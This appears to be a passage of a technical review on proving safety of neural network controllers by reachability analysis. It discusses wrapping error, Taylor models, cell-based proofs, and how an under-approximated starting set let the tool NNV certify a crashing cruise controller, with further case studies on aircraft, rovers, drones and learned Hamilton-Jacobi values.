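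e^(LT)·ρ/2 + (e^(LT) − 1)·(P·h + ρ/2 + ρ/(2Lh)).

As the step shrinks, the term P·h shrinks too, but the last term grows because every step rounds the states again. If L, P and T are all 1 and the grid spacing is 0.001, the bound is 0.18 for steps of 0.1, falls to 0.11 for steps of 0.01 and rises to 0.86 for steps of 0.001. Rieger and Wawryk avoid this growth by shrinking the grid spacing with the square of the step.

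Their sets are close to the true ones but may not contain them. A program would have to enlarge such a set by the whole error bound, and add a margin for the time between steps, before using it in a safety proof.

A better shape can reduce wrapping. A zonotope stays a zonotope when it rotates, so the square in the example would not grow. But uncertain inputs add new edges at every step, and when there are too many, the program has to replace the zonotope with a simpler one, which causes wrapping again. Maler describes a "lazy" method for linear plants that avoids this. The program stores the set as an unevaluated sum. To check safety, it simplifies a copy, which it never uses to compute the next step. A first prototype calculated 1,000 steps of a system with 200 variables within two minutes.

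The lazy method fails when the plant switches to another mode of motion, because the program must then simplify the set before continuing. A neural controller causes a similar problem at every sample, since the new command is a nonlinear function of the state.

### Taylor models and their remainders

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval called the remainder. Time is one of the polynomial's variables, so the model covers every instant of the step without a separate enlargement. The starting state is another variable, so the model also relates each later state to its starting state. Wrapping therefore mainly affects the remainder, which is usually small.

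The polynomial is easy to compute, but the program has to prove that the remainder is large enough. One way, which Maler mentions briefly, is to use the Picard operator. This operator takes a candidate curve g and returns the curve

x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(s)) ds.

The true trajectory is the only curve that the operator leaves unchanged, and applying the operator repeatedly makes other curves converge to it. The program picks a trial remainder, which together with the polynomial forms a tube. If the operator maps every curve in the tube back into the tube, the true trajectory must lie there too.

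For example, take the plant ẋ = −x with x(0) = 1, a step of 0.1 and the polynomial 1 − t. If the program guesses a remainder of ±0.001, the operator returns 1 − t with a remainder between −0.0001 and 0.0051. This interval extends beyond the guess, so the program rejects the guess. The rejection is correct because the true trajectory is 0.0048 above the polynomial at the end of the step. If the program guesses ±0.01, the operator returns a remainder between −0.001 and 0.006. This lies inside the guess, so the program accepts the tube and can keep the narrower interval.

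The state at the end of the step, including its remainder, becomes the starting state for the next. If the step is too long, every guess may fail the test, and the program then has to shorten the step or use a higher-order polynomial. A poor choice of step therefore produces a failed run rather than a false certificate, provided that the program performs the test instead of relying on an estimated remainder.

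### Cells that cover every state

Cells do for states what steps do for time. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, cut the whole state space into cells and follow the system from cell to cell:

1. For each cell, a program for network verification finds every command that the network gives anywhere in the cell.
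2. The method assumes that each of these commands can occur in any state of the cell, and it bounds the states that can follow.
3. It marks every cell that overlaps this bound as reachable.

Each step can only add states or commands, so the result is sound for cells of any size if the cells leave no gaps and the bounds are correct. Larger cells make proofs fail more often.

Julian and Kochenderfer tested the method on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. They wanted to prove that the car reaches the top from every starting state. The proof fails if a cell appears among its own successors, because they could not then rule out that the car stays in it forever. They split such cells and ended up with 341,523 cells, many of them in regions where the car is slow and barely changes position in one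 time step. For the same reason, shorter time steps would require smaller cells. The proof succeeded, even with random disturbances of up to 0.25 on commands of −1, 0 or 1.

The first step of the method is the easiest place to lose soundness. Julian and Kochenderfer compared three ways of finding the commands in each cell:

| Method | Commands found, all cells together | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
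| ReluVal, which bounds the network's outputs with intervals | 344,127 | 73 seconds | None |
| Reluplex, which searches for an input that produces a given command | 344,130 | 16 hours | 3 commands too many, from points just outside a cell |
| 100 random samples | 344,126 | 173 seconds | 1 command too few |

Only the missing command could cause a false certificate. Random sampling gave the wrong result for one of more than 340,000 cells, and its output alone would not have shown which one.

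Cells can also be used to simplify the plant's equation. In hybridisation, which Maler describes, the program replaces the equation in each cell with a linear one and adds a set that contains the error at every point of the cell. For instance, if the equation is ẋ = x², the program can replace x² with x on the cell [0, 1], with an error between −0.25 and 0. On [0, 0.5] it can use 0.5x, with an error between −0.0625 and 0. Both versions are sound, but an analyst who enlarged the cells and kept the error set of the smaller ones would lose the guarantee. Maler considers a fixed grid impractical beyond three dimensions because a set can spread into too many neighbouring cells.

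### Rounding the state

A program can round each state to the nearest grid point and run the network only there, instead of bounding the network's output over a whole cell. One of the ACAS Xu analyses discussed later does this. The method needs only a finite number of ordinary network evaluations and no verification program for the network, but the proof holds only for a controller that rounds its input in the same way before computing a command.

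Suppose a network steers the cart with u = −0.5x, except for a training fault between 2.2 and 2.4, where the command drops sharply and reaches −4 at x = 2.3. A cart that starts at 2.3 is at −1.7 one second later, off the track. If the program rounds positions to multiples of 0.5, it evaluates the network at 2 and 2.5 but nowhere between them, so it misses the fault and certifies the cart. Covering cells prevent this because, whatever their size, one of them contains 2.3. The range of commands for that cell includes −4, so the proof fails.

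The certificate would be correct if the cart's software also rounded the position to multiples of 0.5 before passing it to the network. Otherwise the analyst has to widen each command by the most that rounding can change it. Rounding moves the position by up to 0.25, so if the command changes by at most K per metre, the margin must be 0.25·K. Near the fault K is about 29, so the margin exceeds 7 and the proof fails, as it should. But K has to come from a proven bound on the network. An analyst who estimated it from the commands at the grid points would get K = 0.5, widen each command by only 0.125, and certify the faulty cart again.

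## The cruise controller that was certified despite known crashes

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained a cruise controller that causes crashes, then found parameters under which the tool NNV certified it anyway. They describe the experiment in a few paragraphs of an appendix to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Most of the paper presents a different way of verifying neural controllers, which had first revealed the crashes.

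### A car that follows another

A car follows another car that drives at a constant speed. The distance between them is p, and v is the rate at which p changes, so v is negative when the rear car is closing in. A neural network reads p and v at least every 0.1 seconds and sets an acceleration a between −100 and 100, where 100 is full braking. The plant is ṗ = v and v̇ = a, and the cars collide if p falls to 0. Some formulas in the paper give a the opposite sign, but this section uses the sign from the constraints in the actual check. The paper gives no unit of length. If the unit is metres, full braking is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so this is a test problem and not a model of a real car.

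If B is the strength of full braking, a car that closes in at speed |v| needs a distance of v²/(2B) before it stops getting closer. The invariant is therefore

p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v².

Teuber and colleagues set B to 100, which puts the edge of the invariant at v = −20 when p = 2 and at v = −31.6 when p = 5. If the car closes in faster than that, it will crash even if it brakes fully. A car exactly on the edge has to brake fully the whole way, and it touches the other car just as their speeds match. Since this counts as a collision, the second inequality should, strictly speaking, be 2Bp > v².

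### Control envelopes and the tool N3V

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is used to prove statements about programs that contain differential equations. In dL, the formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every run of the program α. Teuber and colleagues write the closed loop as a program that repeats two steps, a command and the plant's motion, any number of times. They prove that p > 0 holds after every run that starts in the invariant. Because the number of repetitions has no limit, the proof covers a trip of any length.

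This proof doesn't involve the network yet. In its place, the program contains a control envelope, which is a rule that lists the permitted commands for each state and leaves the choice among them open. With T = 0.1 as the longest time between two commands, the envelope permits three things:

- The car may always brake fully.
- It may keep its speed (a = 0) if 2B(p + Tv) > v².
- It may use any other acceleration a if 2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)², provided it also avoids a collision during the period.

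The brackets contain the distance and speed at the end of the period, so the second and third conditions require the car to still be inside the invariant at that point. The proviso covers a car that stops closing in partway through the period, because its distance is smallest before the end.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof for the envelope. The ModelPlex method then turns the envelope into a formula that tests one command in one state. If the network's command passes this test in every state of the invariant, the network stays within the envelope, and the safety proof also applies to the network. Checking the network alone is enough because the formula already accounts for the plant's motion.

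The formula contains squares, while most programs for network verification accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built N3V, also called NCubeV, which works with ReLU networks:

1. N3V encloses each curve in the formula between straight pieces and divides the states into regions with linear conditions.
2. The network verifier nnenum finds all parts of these regions where the network might break the conditions. Within each part, the network's command is a linear function of the state.
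3. The solver Z3 checks each part against the original formula and discards the false alarms.

N3V's setting N controls how fine the straight pieces are. On the crashing network, N3V took 87 seconds with N = 1, 300 seconds with N = 2 and 139 seconds with N = 3. N can't change the verdict, because the straight pieces only produce candidates and the last step is exact. N3V is sound and complete for this type of question.

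In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. N3V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the state space. These commands appear only in rare sequences of gusts, which the random wind of the test flights almost never produced. Z3 was limited to 4 seconds for each exact check. The analysis took 4.1 hours and confirmed counterexamples in 72 regions. Regions that Z3 could not settle in time presumably remained classified as potentially unsafe, so a short limit would cause false alarms but would not hide crashes.

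N3V's guarantee for the cruise controller also covers only distances up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200. The model drops any run that leaves this range, so if the car falls more than 100 behind and later catches up, the certificate no longer covers it. In the model, the car in front also never brakes. A later paper, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025), proves that no collisions occur in a model of highway driving in which the reaction time may vary. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses the limited precision of real computers.

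### The unsafe network and its successor

The crashing network, ACC Large, has four layers of 64 ReLU neurons. Teuber and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, using rewards from simulated drives. N3V found that the network gives unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs. The researchers simulated drives starting from these inputs and found one that ends in a crash after a wrong decision near p = 5 and v = −25.

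This state is well inside the invariant. At a closing speed of 25, the car needs a distance of 3.125 to stop closing in under full braking, and it has 5. But if it keeps its speed for one control period, it covers 2.5 and has only 2.5 left, less than the 3.125 it still needs. To stay in the invariant, the network has to brake with at least 21.6, about a fifth of full power. The paper doesn't give the command that the network chose.

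Teuber and colleagues then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the simulated drives in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, N3V certified the retrained network everywhere except at distances below 0.08 with v between −2 and 0.1. They propose a backup controller that brakes in this region. Without one, the certificate would not hold for unlimited time, because a car could drive from the verified states into the unverified ones.

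### Other tools on the same car

For comparison, Teuber and colleagues ran four tools from the 2022 ARCH-COMP competition on a small part of the problem. All four compute reachable sets for the whole closed loop.

| Tool | Configurations tried | Share of states | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 0.009% | 711 seconds | Safe for 0.1 seconds |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 0.009% | Not given | Unknown |
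| CORA | 10 | 0.009% | Not given | Unknown |
| POLAR | 12 | 0.009% | Not given | Unknown |
| N3V | 1 | 100% | 124 seconds | Safe for unlimited time |

In a June 2024 preprint, Teuber and colleagues gave N3V's time as 87 seconds, which is how long it took to find the original network unsafe. The 124 seconds in the final version is the time it took to certify the retrained network. They write that the other tools ran on ACC Large, but N3V's "safe" can only refer to the retrained network, so the five rows may not all describe the same controller.

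NNV's 0.1 seconds equal one control period. If every part of the state space took as long as this one, NNV would need about three months to cover one control period for all states.

The table compares tools that solve different problems. NNV, JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR follow a set of states for a limited time, and their developers don't claim the tools can prove safety for longer. Teuber and colleagues make the same point when they compare closed-loop tools to a hammer and unlimited-time safety to a screw. None of the four tools gave a wrong answer in this test.

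Exact solvers also failed to produce an answer. Teuber and colleagues gave N3V's formula and the network to six general-purpose solvers. Three found no answer within 12 hours, one ran out of memory, and Z3 and its variant Z3++ returned "unknown".

### Turning the invariant into a question for NNV

A proof by invariant only has to cover one control period, so NNV could in principle provide a guarantee with no time limit. Teuber and colleagues attempted such a proof in a second, more detailed comparison.

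NNV seemed well suited to the task. According to its developers' own paper, *NNV the neural network verification tool for deep neural networks*, the tool can compute exact reachable sets for linear plants with ReLU controllers, and one of its case studies was also a cruise controller. The difficulty was the curved edge of the invariant, because NNV accepts only sets with straight edges. Teuber and colleagues had to approximate the curve, and did so with three parameters:

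- **σ** is the width of a stripe. They cut the distances into stripes from p₀ to p₀ + σ and checked each stripe separately.
- **ε** is a distance from the edge of the invariant. In each stripe, the starting speeds run from −√(2Bp) + ε up to TB/2, which is 5, so the check leaves out all states within ε of the edge.
- **ρ** is the length of the straight pieces that describe the unsafe set, which here is everything outside the invariant.

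Dropping speeds above 5 does no harm, because at those speeds the car is falling back so fast that even full acceleration can't bring it closer within one period.

Teuber and colleagues made the starting set too small because a slightly too large one, which the rule of direction requires, would contain states outside the invariant, where a crash is already unavoidable. For instance, a box that covers the whole invariant between p = 2 and p = 2.25 has to include closing speeds up to 21.2. At p = 2, a car closing in that fast crashes whatever it does, so the check would fail even for a perfect controller.

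A starting set that stops exactly at the edge doesn't work either, so ε had to be greater than zero. From p = 2 and v = −20, full braking takes the car to p = 0.5 and v = −10 after one period, which is also exactly on the edge. With a braking force of 99 instead of 100, the car would end up outside. Any looseness in the calculation therefore makes the proof fail, even for a network that always brakes fully.

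With σ = 0.25, ε = 5 and ρ = 1, NNV certified the retrained network for distances between 2 and 3. With the same settings, it also certified the original ACC Large, which Teuber and colleagues already knew to be unsafe. The retrained network is in fact safe at those distances, but the certificate doesn't establish this, because NNV evidently can't distinguish the two networks with these settings.

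### One stripe in numbers

The stripe from p = 2 to p = 2.25 shows what ε removes. At p = 2 the invariant contains closing speeds up to 20, but with ε = 5 the check covers only those up to 15, leaving out the fastest quarter. The table gives the braking a car at p = 2 needs to stay in the invariant for one period, calculated from the formula in the envelope.

| Closing speed at p = 2 | Braking needed (100 is full power) | Covered with ε = 5? |
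|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | No |
| 18 | 73.5 | No |
| 16 | 47.2 | No |
| 15 | 34.2 | Yes |
| 12 | None | Yes |

The check omits every state at p = 2 that requires more than about a third of full braking. A network that brakes too weakly in an emergency could therefore pass, as long as it brakes moderately at lower speeds. Teuber and colleagues note that leaving out inputs near the edge removes the states most prone to unsafe behaviour.

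The check can even certify a controller that crashes from a state the check covers. For example, a controller that always brakes with 50 goes from p = 2 and v = −15 to p = 0.75 and v = −10 in one period. The invariant allows closing speeds up to 12.2 at that distance, so the car is still inside the invariant, and the controller passes the check in this stripe and in the other three up to p = 3. But in the second period the car needs to brake with at least 63.4. The controller brakes with 50 again, and the car hits the other car 0.2 seconds after the start, at v = −5.

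The check left out the state in which the second period began, so the proof fails in the same way as the faulty invariant check for the cart whose controller had the wrong sign.

### What each parameter can hide

Teuber and colleagues blame the false result on a coarse approximation and don't examine the three parameters separately, but their description of the encoding is enough to infer what effect each one can have.

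The largest loss comes from ε, which removes about 24% of the states in the first stripe in which the car is closing in. Only about 3% of all inputs to ACC Large lead to unsafe commands, so the removed strip could easily contain all the unsafe inputs in this stripe, if they lie near the edge.

The effect of σ depends on the shape of the starting set, which the paper doesn't specify. If each stripe is a plain box, its speed limit must be low enough for the narrowest part of the invariant, at p₀. In the first stripe, the box then caps the closing speed at 15, although at p = 2.25 the invariant extends to 21.2 and ε alone would limit the speed to 16.2. This removes another 3% of the closing states, and wider stripes would remove more. If the starting set has a sloping edge instead, the loss is negligible at this width.

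By contrast, a larger ρ should only make the proof harder. The edge of the invariant curves so that a straight line between two of its points lies inside the invariant. Replacing the curve with straight pieces therefore enlarges the unsafe set, and some harmless states count as failures. On a piece from p = 0 to p = 1, the straight line allows a closing speed of only 3.5 at p = 0.25, where the invariant allows 7.1. A larger ρ can thus cause false alarms but not missed crashes, provided the program enlarges the unsafe set as described.

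Another possible gap arises because the unsafe set extends only from the smallest distance the car can reach up to p₀. A car that starts in the stripe could end the period between p₀ and p₀ + σ, where the check has no unsafe states. With these numbers the gap is harmless. At a distance of 2 or more, a car is outside the invariant only if it is closing in faster than 20. To end a period like that, it must have started the period closing in faster than 10, because its speed changes by at most 10 in one period, and it must have come at least 1.5 closer. From the first stripe, it would end at a distance of 0.75 or less, where the unsafe set does apply. The gap would matter only if the stripes were about 1.5 wide or more.

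### How strong the evidence is

NNV received a starting set that left out dangerous states, and a correct answer about that set doesn't establish safety for the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't show a bug in NNV. Teuber and colleagues put "verify" in quotation marks and write that under-approximating the invariant "immediately upends any soundness or completeness guarantees". They also had to add a routine to NNV, because the region outside the invariant isn't convex and NNV could not check it as a single set. An error in that routine could also produce a false certificate, and the paper reports no separate test of the routine.

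It is also unclear whether the certificate was false for the states it covered. The only crash that Teuber and colleagues locate in the text involves a decision near p = 5, and NNV certified the network for distances between 2 and 3. Choosing ε = 5 would not have excluded that crash either, because at p = 5 the check would have included closing speeds up to 26.6, and the car was closing at about 25. They say that NNV certified the network "despite concrete counterexamples", which suggests that there are others between 2 and 3, and they refer to a plot of the unsafe regions, but they give no coordinates for any in that range. If there were none, the certificate would be true for a single period from those distances and would be false only if taken as proof that the car never crashes.

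Teuber and colleagues tested only one combination of parameters. They write that the right choice is "highly influential, but equally unclear", but they don't report how the verdict changes as each parameter varies. A run with ε = 1 on the original network would have helped, because a failed proof there would have suggested that the dropped strip caused the false certification. They also had an interest in the outcome, because they were presenting a competing tool. However, they published their code in an archived release, *samysweb/NCubeV* (2024), which they say includes logs and the other tools' configurations, so anyone can repeat the comparison. NNV's developers don't appear to have published a reply.

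Teuber and colleagues may be too pessimistic in concluding that neither a starting set that is too large nor one that is too small gives useful results. An analyst could take the smaller set as the invariant and require every trajectory to end the period inside it. Full braking would pass this test. From p = 2 and v = −15 it leads to p = 1 and v = −5, where the smaller set allows closing speeds up to 9.1. The controller that always brakes with 50 would fail, because it ends the first period at a closing speed of 10, where the limit is 7.2. Such a proof would be sound, but it would cover only cars that start in the smaller set, and the analyst would have to check every distance the car can reach instead of only those between 2 and 3. The retrained network might not pass, since its training did not require it to stay that far from the edge.

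## Experiments that vary the time step, the control frequency or the cells

Most errors in published experiments are harmless, because the program only stops proving safety for a system that is probably safe. A few are dangerous because they could make an unsafe system appear safe. In these, the calculation covers only sampled states, only separate moments in time, or only most of the sensor errors that occur.

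### A taxiing aircraft at four control frequencies

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) checks one controller at four control frequencies. The controller steers an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing photographs the runway, and a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line (p) and its heading error (θ) from the image. The steering angle is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with p in metres and the angles in degrees. The aircraft moves according to ṗ = 5 sin θ and θ̇ = tan φ.

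Nobody can mathematically describe every image the camera might take, so a second network generates an image from p, θ and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The two networks together form a single network whose input is the state, and a program can analyse it like any other controller.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divided the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 equal cells and identified the cells from which the aircraft can't leave the runway. They kept the network, the plant and the cells the same and changed only the control frequency.

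| Control frequency | Control periods in 20 seconds | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 20 | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 40 | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 200 | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 2,000 | 0% |

An aircraft that corrects its course a hundred times a second should steer at least as well as one that does so once a second, so the 0% almost certainly comes from the verification method. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues attribute it to errors that accumulate at every step, and a rough calculation shows how. The grid covers at least 20 metres and 20 degrees, so each cell is at least 0.16 metres by 0.16 degrees. Within that range, in a hundredth of a second, an aircraft moves sideways by less than 0.01 metres and turns by at most 0.12 degrees. The states reachable from a cell after one step therefore still overlap that cell and spill slightly into the next one.

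The program marks both cells as fully reachable. At the next step it starts from the whole neighbouring cell, and some of the states it reaches from there lie in the cell after that. In the calculation, the aircraft can therefore keep its heading and shift sideways by one cell every hundredth of a second, crossing all 128 cells in 1.28 seconds. At 1 Hz the aircraft can turn by up to 12 degrees between samples, which is many cells, so the same rounding has little effect. To compensate for steps a hundred times shorter, the cells would have to be about a hundred times narrower in both directions, so the program would need about 10,000 times as many.

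The percentages for low frequencies may be slightly too high, because the published algorithm links each cell only to the cells that the aircraft can occupy at the end of a step. Suppose an aircraft controlled at 1 Hz is 2 centimetres inside the edge of the runway and points outwards by 3.4 degrees. With perfect estimates of p and θ, it steers back and is 11 centimetres inside the edge one second later, but during that second it goes about 4 centimetres off the runway. The algorithm computes the states in between but uses them for a different check.

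### Replacing the network with linear formulas

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues propose a method in which the number of steps no longer depends on the control frequency. It treats the network as reacting continuously and replaces it in each cell with a linear formula plus an error range:

1. The program simulates random runs from the cell, draws a box around their start and end points, and enlarges the box.
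2. It fits a linear formula to the network's outputs in the box and takes the largest deviations it finds as the error range.
3. CORA computes the states that can follow within one time step if the command may lie anywhere in that range.
4. If any state during the step falls outside the box, the program enlarges the box and starts again.

With the same 16,384 cells, this method classified 84% as safe. The check in step 4 makes up for the random simulations in step 1, but the error range in step 2 still has to be proved, because it is only the largest deviation found.

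ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to obtain this proof with two network verification programs, α,β-CROWN and nnenum. For about 80% of the cells, the programs could neither confirm nor refute the error range, although α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours for each query. Most of the other cells passed, but in a few the network deviated by about 5% more than the range allowed. They then widened every range by 10% and repeated the analysis, which classified 83% of the cells as safe.

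The verdict is therefore not very sensitive to the width of the error range. But it isn't yet a proof, because the wider range may still be too narrow in some of the cells that the programs could not settle. The verdict is also for an aircraft that steers continuously, so an engineer would have to add a margin for the delay between samples before using it for a 100 Hz controller.

### Where the mountain car needs small cells

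In the mountain car proof by Julian and Kochenderfer, no cell may be one of its own successors, so cells must be small where the car moves slowly. Each time step changes the car's position by its velocity, which ranges from −0.07 to 0.07. At top speed, the car leaves a cell 0.07 wide in one step. At a velocity of 0.001, the cell must be seventy times narrower, unless the velocity changes enough to take the car out of the cell.

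Two places on the track also needed small cells. At the bottom of the valley, gravity hardly changes the car's velocity. Partway up the hill, around position 0.4, full power barely overcomes gravity, so the car climbs very slowly. With larger cells there, the calculation would include a car that stays on the slope forever.

The proof covers disturbances of up to 0.25, and simulations give a rough measure of how conservative that limit is. Julian and Kochenderfer simulated 10,000 drives from random starting points with a disturbance that always opposed the engine, and the car reached the top at every disturbance level below 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, there is neither a proof nor a counterexample. Julian and Kochenderfer expect that smaller cells could narrow this gap.

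### Two backward tubes for the same rover

A backward reachable tube contains every state from which a system can enter the unsafe set within a given time. If the computed tube is too large, safe states count as dangerous. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compared the tubes from NNV 2.0 and another method.

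The other is their own version of the Hamilton-Jacobi method. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest distance to the unsafe set that the worst possible disturbance can cause. The distance is negative inside the unsafe set, so a state is safe if its value is above zero. The program solves a differential equation for these values on a grid, working backwards from the end of the time horizon.

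In the test, a rover drives at 1 metre per second towards a goal behind a round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. A network with two layers of 128 neurons steers it, using a position that may be wrong by 0.5 metres in each direction and a heading that may be wrong by 0.1 radians. Both methods analysed the same network with the same errors. The researchers varied how far ahead the tubes extend.

| Time horizon | Hamilton-Jacobi tube (m²·rad) | NNV 2.0 tube (m²·rad) | Ratio |
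|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

The state space has a volume of about 1,257 m²·rad. At 2.5 seconds, NNV's tube has 29% of that volume and the Hamilton-Jacobi tube has 9%. The ratio grows because NNV draws a box around the reachable states after every step, so the wrapping effect builds up.

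Lin and colleagues also ran NNV without these boxes, which lowered the ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04, but the number of separate sets grew so quickly that longer horizons were impractical. With boxes, NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores for all horizons, while the Hamilton-Jacobi method took under 30 seconds on a graphics processor.

These ratios measure how loose NNV is only if the Hamilton-Jacobi tube is correct. The Hamilton-Jacobi method calculates values at 100 grid points in each dimension, and such a numerical solution can err in either direction. A tube that is slightly too small would make NNV look looser than it is and also label some dangerous states safe. Lin and colleagues call their analysis sound but give no bound on the grid error.

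### A gliding drone that needed very short steps

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) used CORA to analyse a drone, a few centimetres in size, that glides like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. A very small network moves the drone's centre of mass every 0.5 seconds to keep the drone close to a straight descent line. The network is easy to analyse, but the aerodynamics are difficult because the equations contain many nonlinear terms.

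CORA had to use time steps of 0.01 seconds, because with longer steps the reachable set grew exponentially until the program crashed. A 20-second flight therefore took 2,000 steps, 50 for each command, and some runs lasted more than 8 hours. The researchers also had to split the range of starting heights. They fixed the other five starting values at single numbers, because the set grew out of control again when they allowed a range in more than one dimension.

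With these settings, CORA proved that one network trained to tolerate small changes in its inputs brings the drone to within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds. CORA could not prove this for a network with ordinary training, though that network may still reach the target.

To make the analysis possible, Kessler and colleagues also simplified the plant by dropping a term from the formula for the angle at which air meets the wing. They added no margin for the difference. This change could hide a real problem, whereas a long time step only made the proof fail.

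### A robot that runs its own checks

A reachability program that runs on a moving robot also has to finish in time. *Case Study* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small wheeled robot that drives around obstacles that were not in its network's training. Every 0.2 seconds, the tool POLAR-Express computes where the network could take the robot next. If the result overlaps an obstacle, a backup controller steers the robot around it until the overlap is gone, and then the network resumes control.

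By default, POLAR-Express calculated 10 steps ahead, using Taylor models and Bernstein polynomials, both of order 2. Yang and colleagues then increased the number of steps, which extends the look-ahead without making the time step smaller.

| Steps ahead | Time under the backup controller | Share of the drive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.97 s | 26.97% |
| 15 | 22.37 s | 27.94% |
| 20 | 25.19 s | 30.6% |
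| 30 | 28.99 s | 32.46% |

These figures put the whole drive at about 78 seconds with 10 steps and 89 seconds with 30. The experiment does not separate justified additional interventions from false alarms. Some are justified because the robot detects obstacles earlier, but others are probably false alarms because over-approximation error accumulates over a longer calculation.

A new calculation was due every 0.2 seconds. With 10 steps, POLAR-Express finished within that time for Taylor models up to order 3, and the order of the Bernstein polynomials made little difference. With 15 steps, it took 0.26 seconds. The robot can travel almost 6 centimetres in that time at its top speed of 0.22 metres per second, so a "safe" result refers to a position that the robot has already left.

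A sound check would start from every position the robot might occupy when the result arrives, allowing for error in the robot's position estimate. Yang and colleagues start from the estimated current position and mention uncertainty as a topic for future work. They also assume without proof that the backup controller is safe.

### Crashes that a finer simulation removed

Prebet and colleagues proved that a car which starts within their invariant and brakes fully never hits the car in front, but in their highway experiment a coarse time step produced crashes that contradicted this theorem. They trained a network to drive, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test drives behind a braking car. They then used N3V to search for unsafe decisions and simulated drives from the states it found. In these simulations, the network crashed 4,852 times in normal traffic and 8,713 times behind a car that braked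 hard.

To check whether the network caused the crashes, they repeated these drives with full braking from the start. The car still crashed in 181 drives in normal traffic and 40 behind the braking car. The theorem rules out these crashes, so the fault had to be in the simulator.

The simulator uses Euler's method. If it moves a braking car at the speed from the start of each step, a car that brakes to a stop from speed v travels v·d/2 too far, where d is the length of a step. If the rear car brakes from 30 metres per second and the front car from 20, the simulated gap between them is half a metre too small with 10 steps per second, but only 5 centimetres too small with 100. Prebet and colleagues illustrate one such "Euler crash", which occurs with 10 steps per second and disappears with 100.

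In almost all cases, the crash caused by the network's own decisions still occurred with the finer step. The false alarm therefore concerned the braking manoeuvre and was not evidence that the network was safe.

The same approximation can also make a simulation show a narrow miss when the cars would have collided. If a car accelerates by 5 metres per second every second, Euler's method with 10 steps per second places it one metre behind its true position after four seconds.

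### Learned values that call unsafe states safe

Grids become impractical for systems with many dimensions, because each added dimension multiplies the number of grid points. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) therefore train a network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi values for systems with up to 80 dimensions, in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. The network's output may be too high or too low at any state, and the training does not bound the error. A learned value function therefore does not prove that a system is safe, however well it performs in tests.

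In this study, "positive" means that the network labels a state safe. The false positive rate is the share of failing states that the network labels safe, so it measures the dangerous error. The false negative rate is the share of successful states that the network labels unsafe. Researchers who build alarms often use the opposite convention, in which "positive" means a detected danger and a false positive is a false alarm.

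In one test, a quadrotor with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate. Feng and colleagues compared their method with DeepReachMPC, an earlier method for learning the values, and with a reinforcement learning method.

| Method | False positive rate | False negative rate | States labelled safe | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReachMPC | 1.95% | 78.40% | 2.06% | 0.63% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.67% | Not defined | 67.67% | 0% |
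| Feng and colleagues | 0.14% | 20.44% | 3.73% | 4.82% |

Few runs succeed with any method because gravity makes failure unavoidable from most random starting states. This also makes a low false positive rate misleading. DeepReachMPC's rate is 1.95%, and because almost all states fail, its false positives make up about 1.9% of all states. The method labels only 2.06% of all states safe, so about 94% of its "safe" labels are wrong. By the same calculation, about 4% are wrong for Feng and colleagues' method.

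The rate can also mislead in the other direction. In a test with two cars in a narrow passage, only 286 of 100,000 runs with the new method failed. The network had labelled all 286 starting states safe, so its false positive rate was 100%, although only about 0.3% of its "safe" labels were wrong. DeepReachMPC had a false positive rate of 0% in the same test because it labelled no states safe.

The time step affects these labels in two ways. The program looks for the best command by trying the extreme settings of each control for one step and comparing the value function at the resulting states. This comparison identifies the best command only if the step is short enough. The value function also takes into account only the states at the ends of steps, so it can miss a collision between them.

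Feng and colleagues report that their method is relatively insensitive to the time step. This is reassuring about the training, but collisions could still happen between steps. If the test runs use the same steps as the value function, they miss the same collisions, so the measured false positive rate stays low.

The researchers also report a "verified volume", the part of the state space in which, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, at most 1% of the states lead to a failure. For the quadrotor, it covers 3.65% of all states with their method and none with the other two. Even with such high confidence, the result limits only the proportion of states that lead to a failure and does not identify which ones do.

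### What a sweep can establish

A sweep repeats an analysis with different settings and records how the verdict changes. Lin and colleagues ran one on a taxiing aircraft much like the one described above. They collected the errors that a network made on test images and asked how large an error the controller could tolerate. The aircraft was safe with a margin that covered 99.68% of the errors but not with one that covered 99.7%, so the controller is close to the limit of the error it can tolerate.

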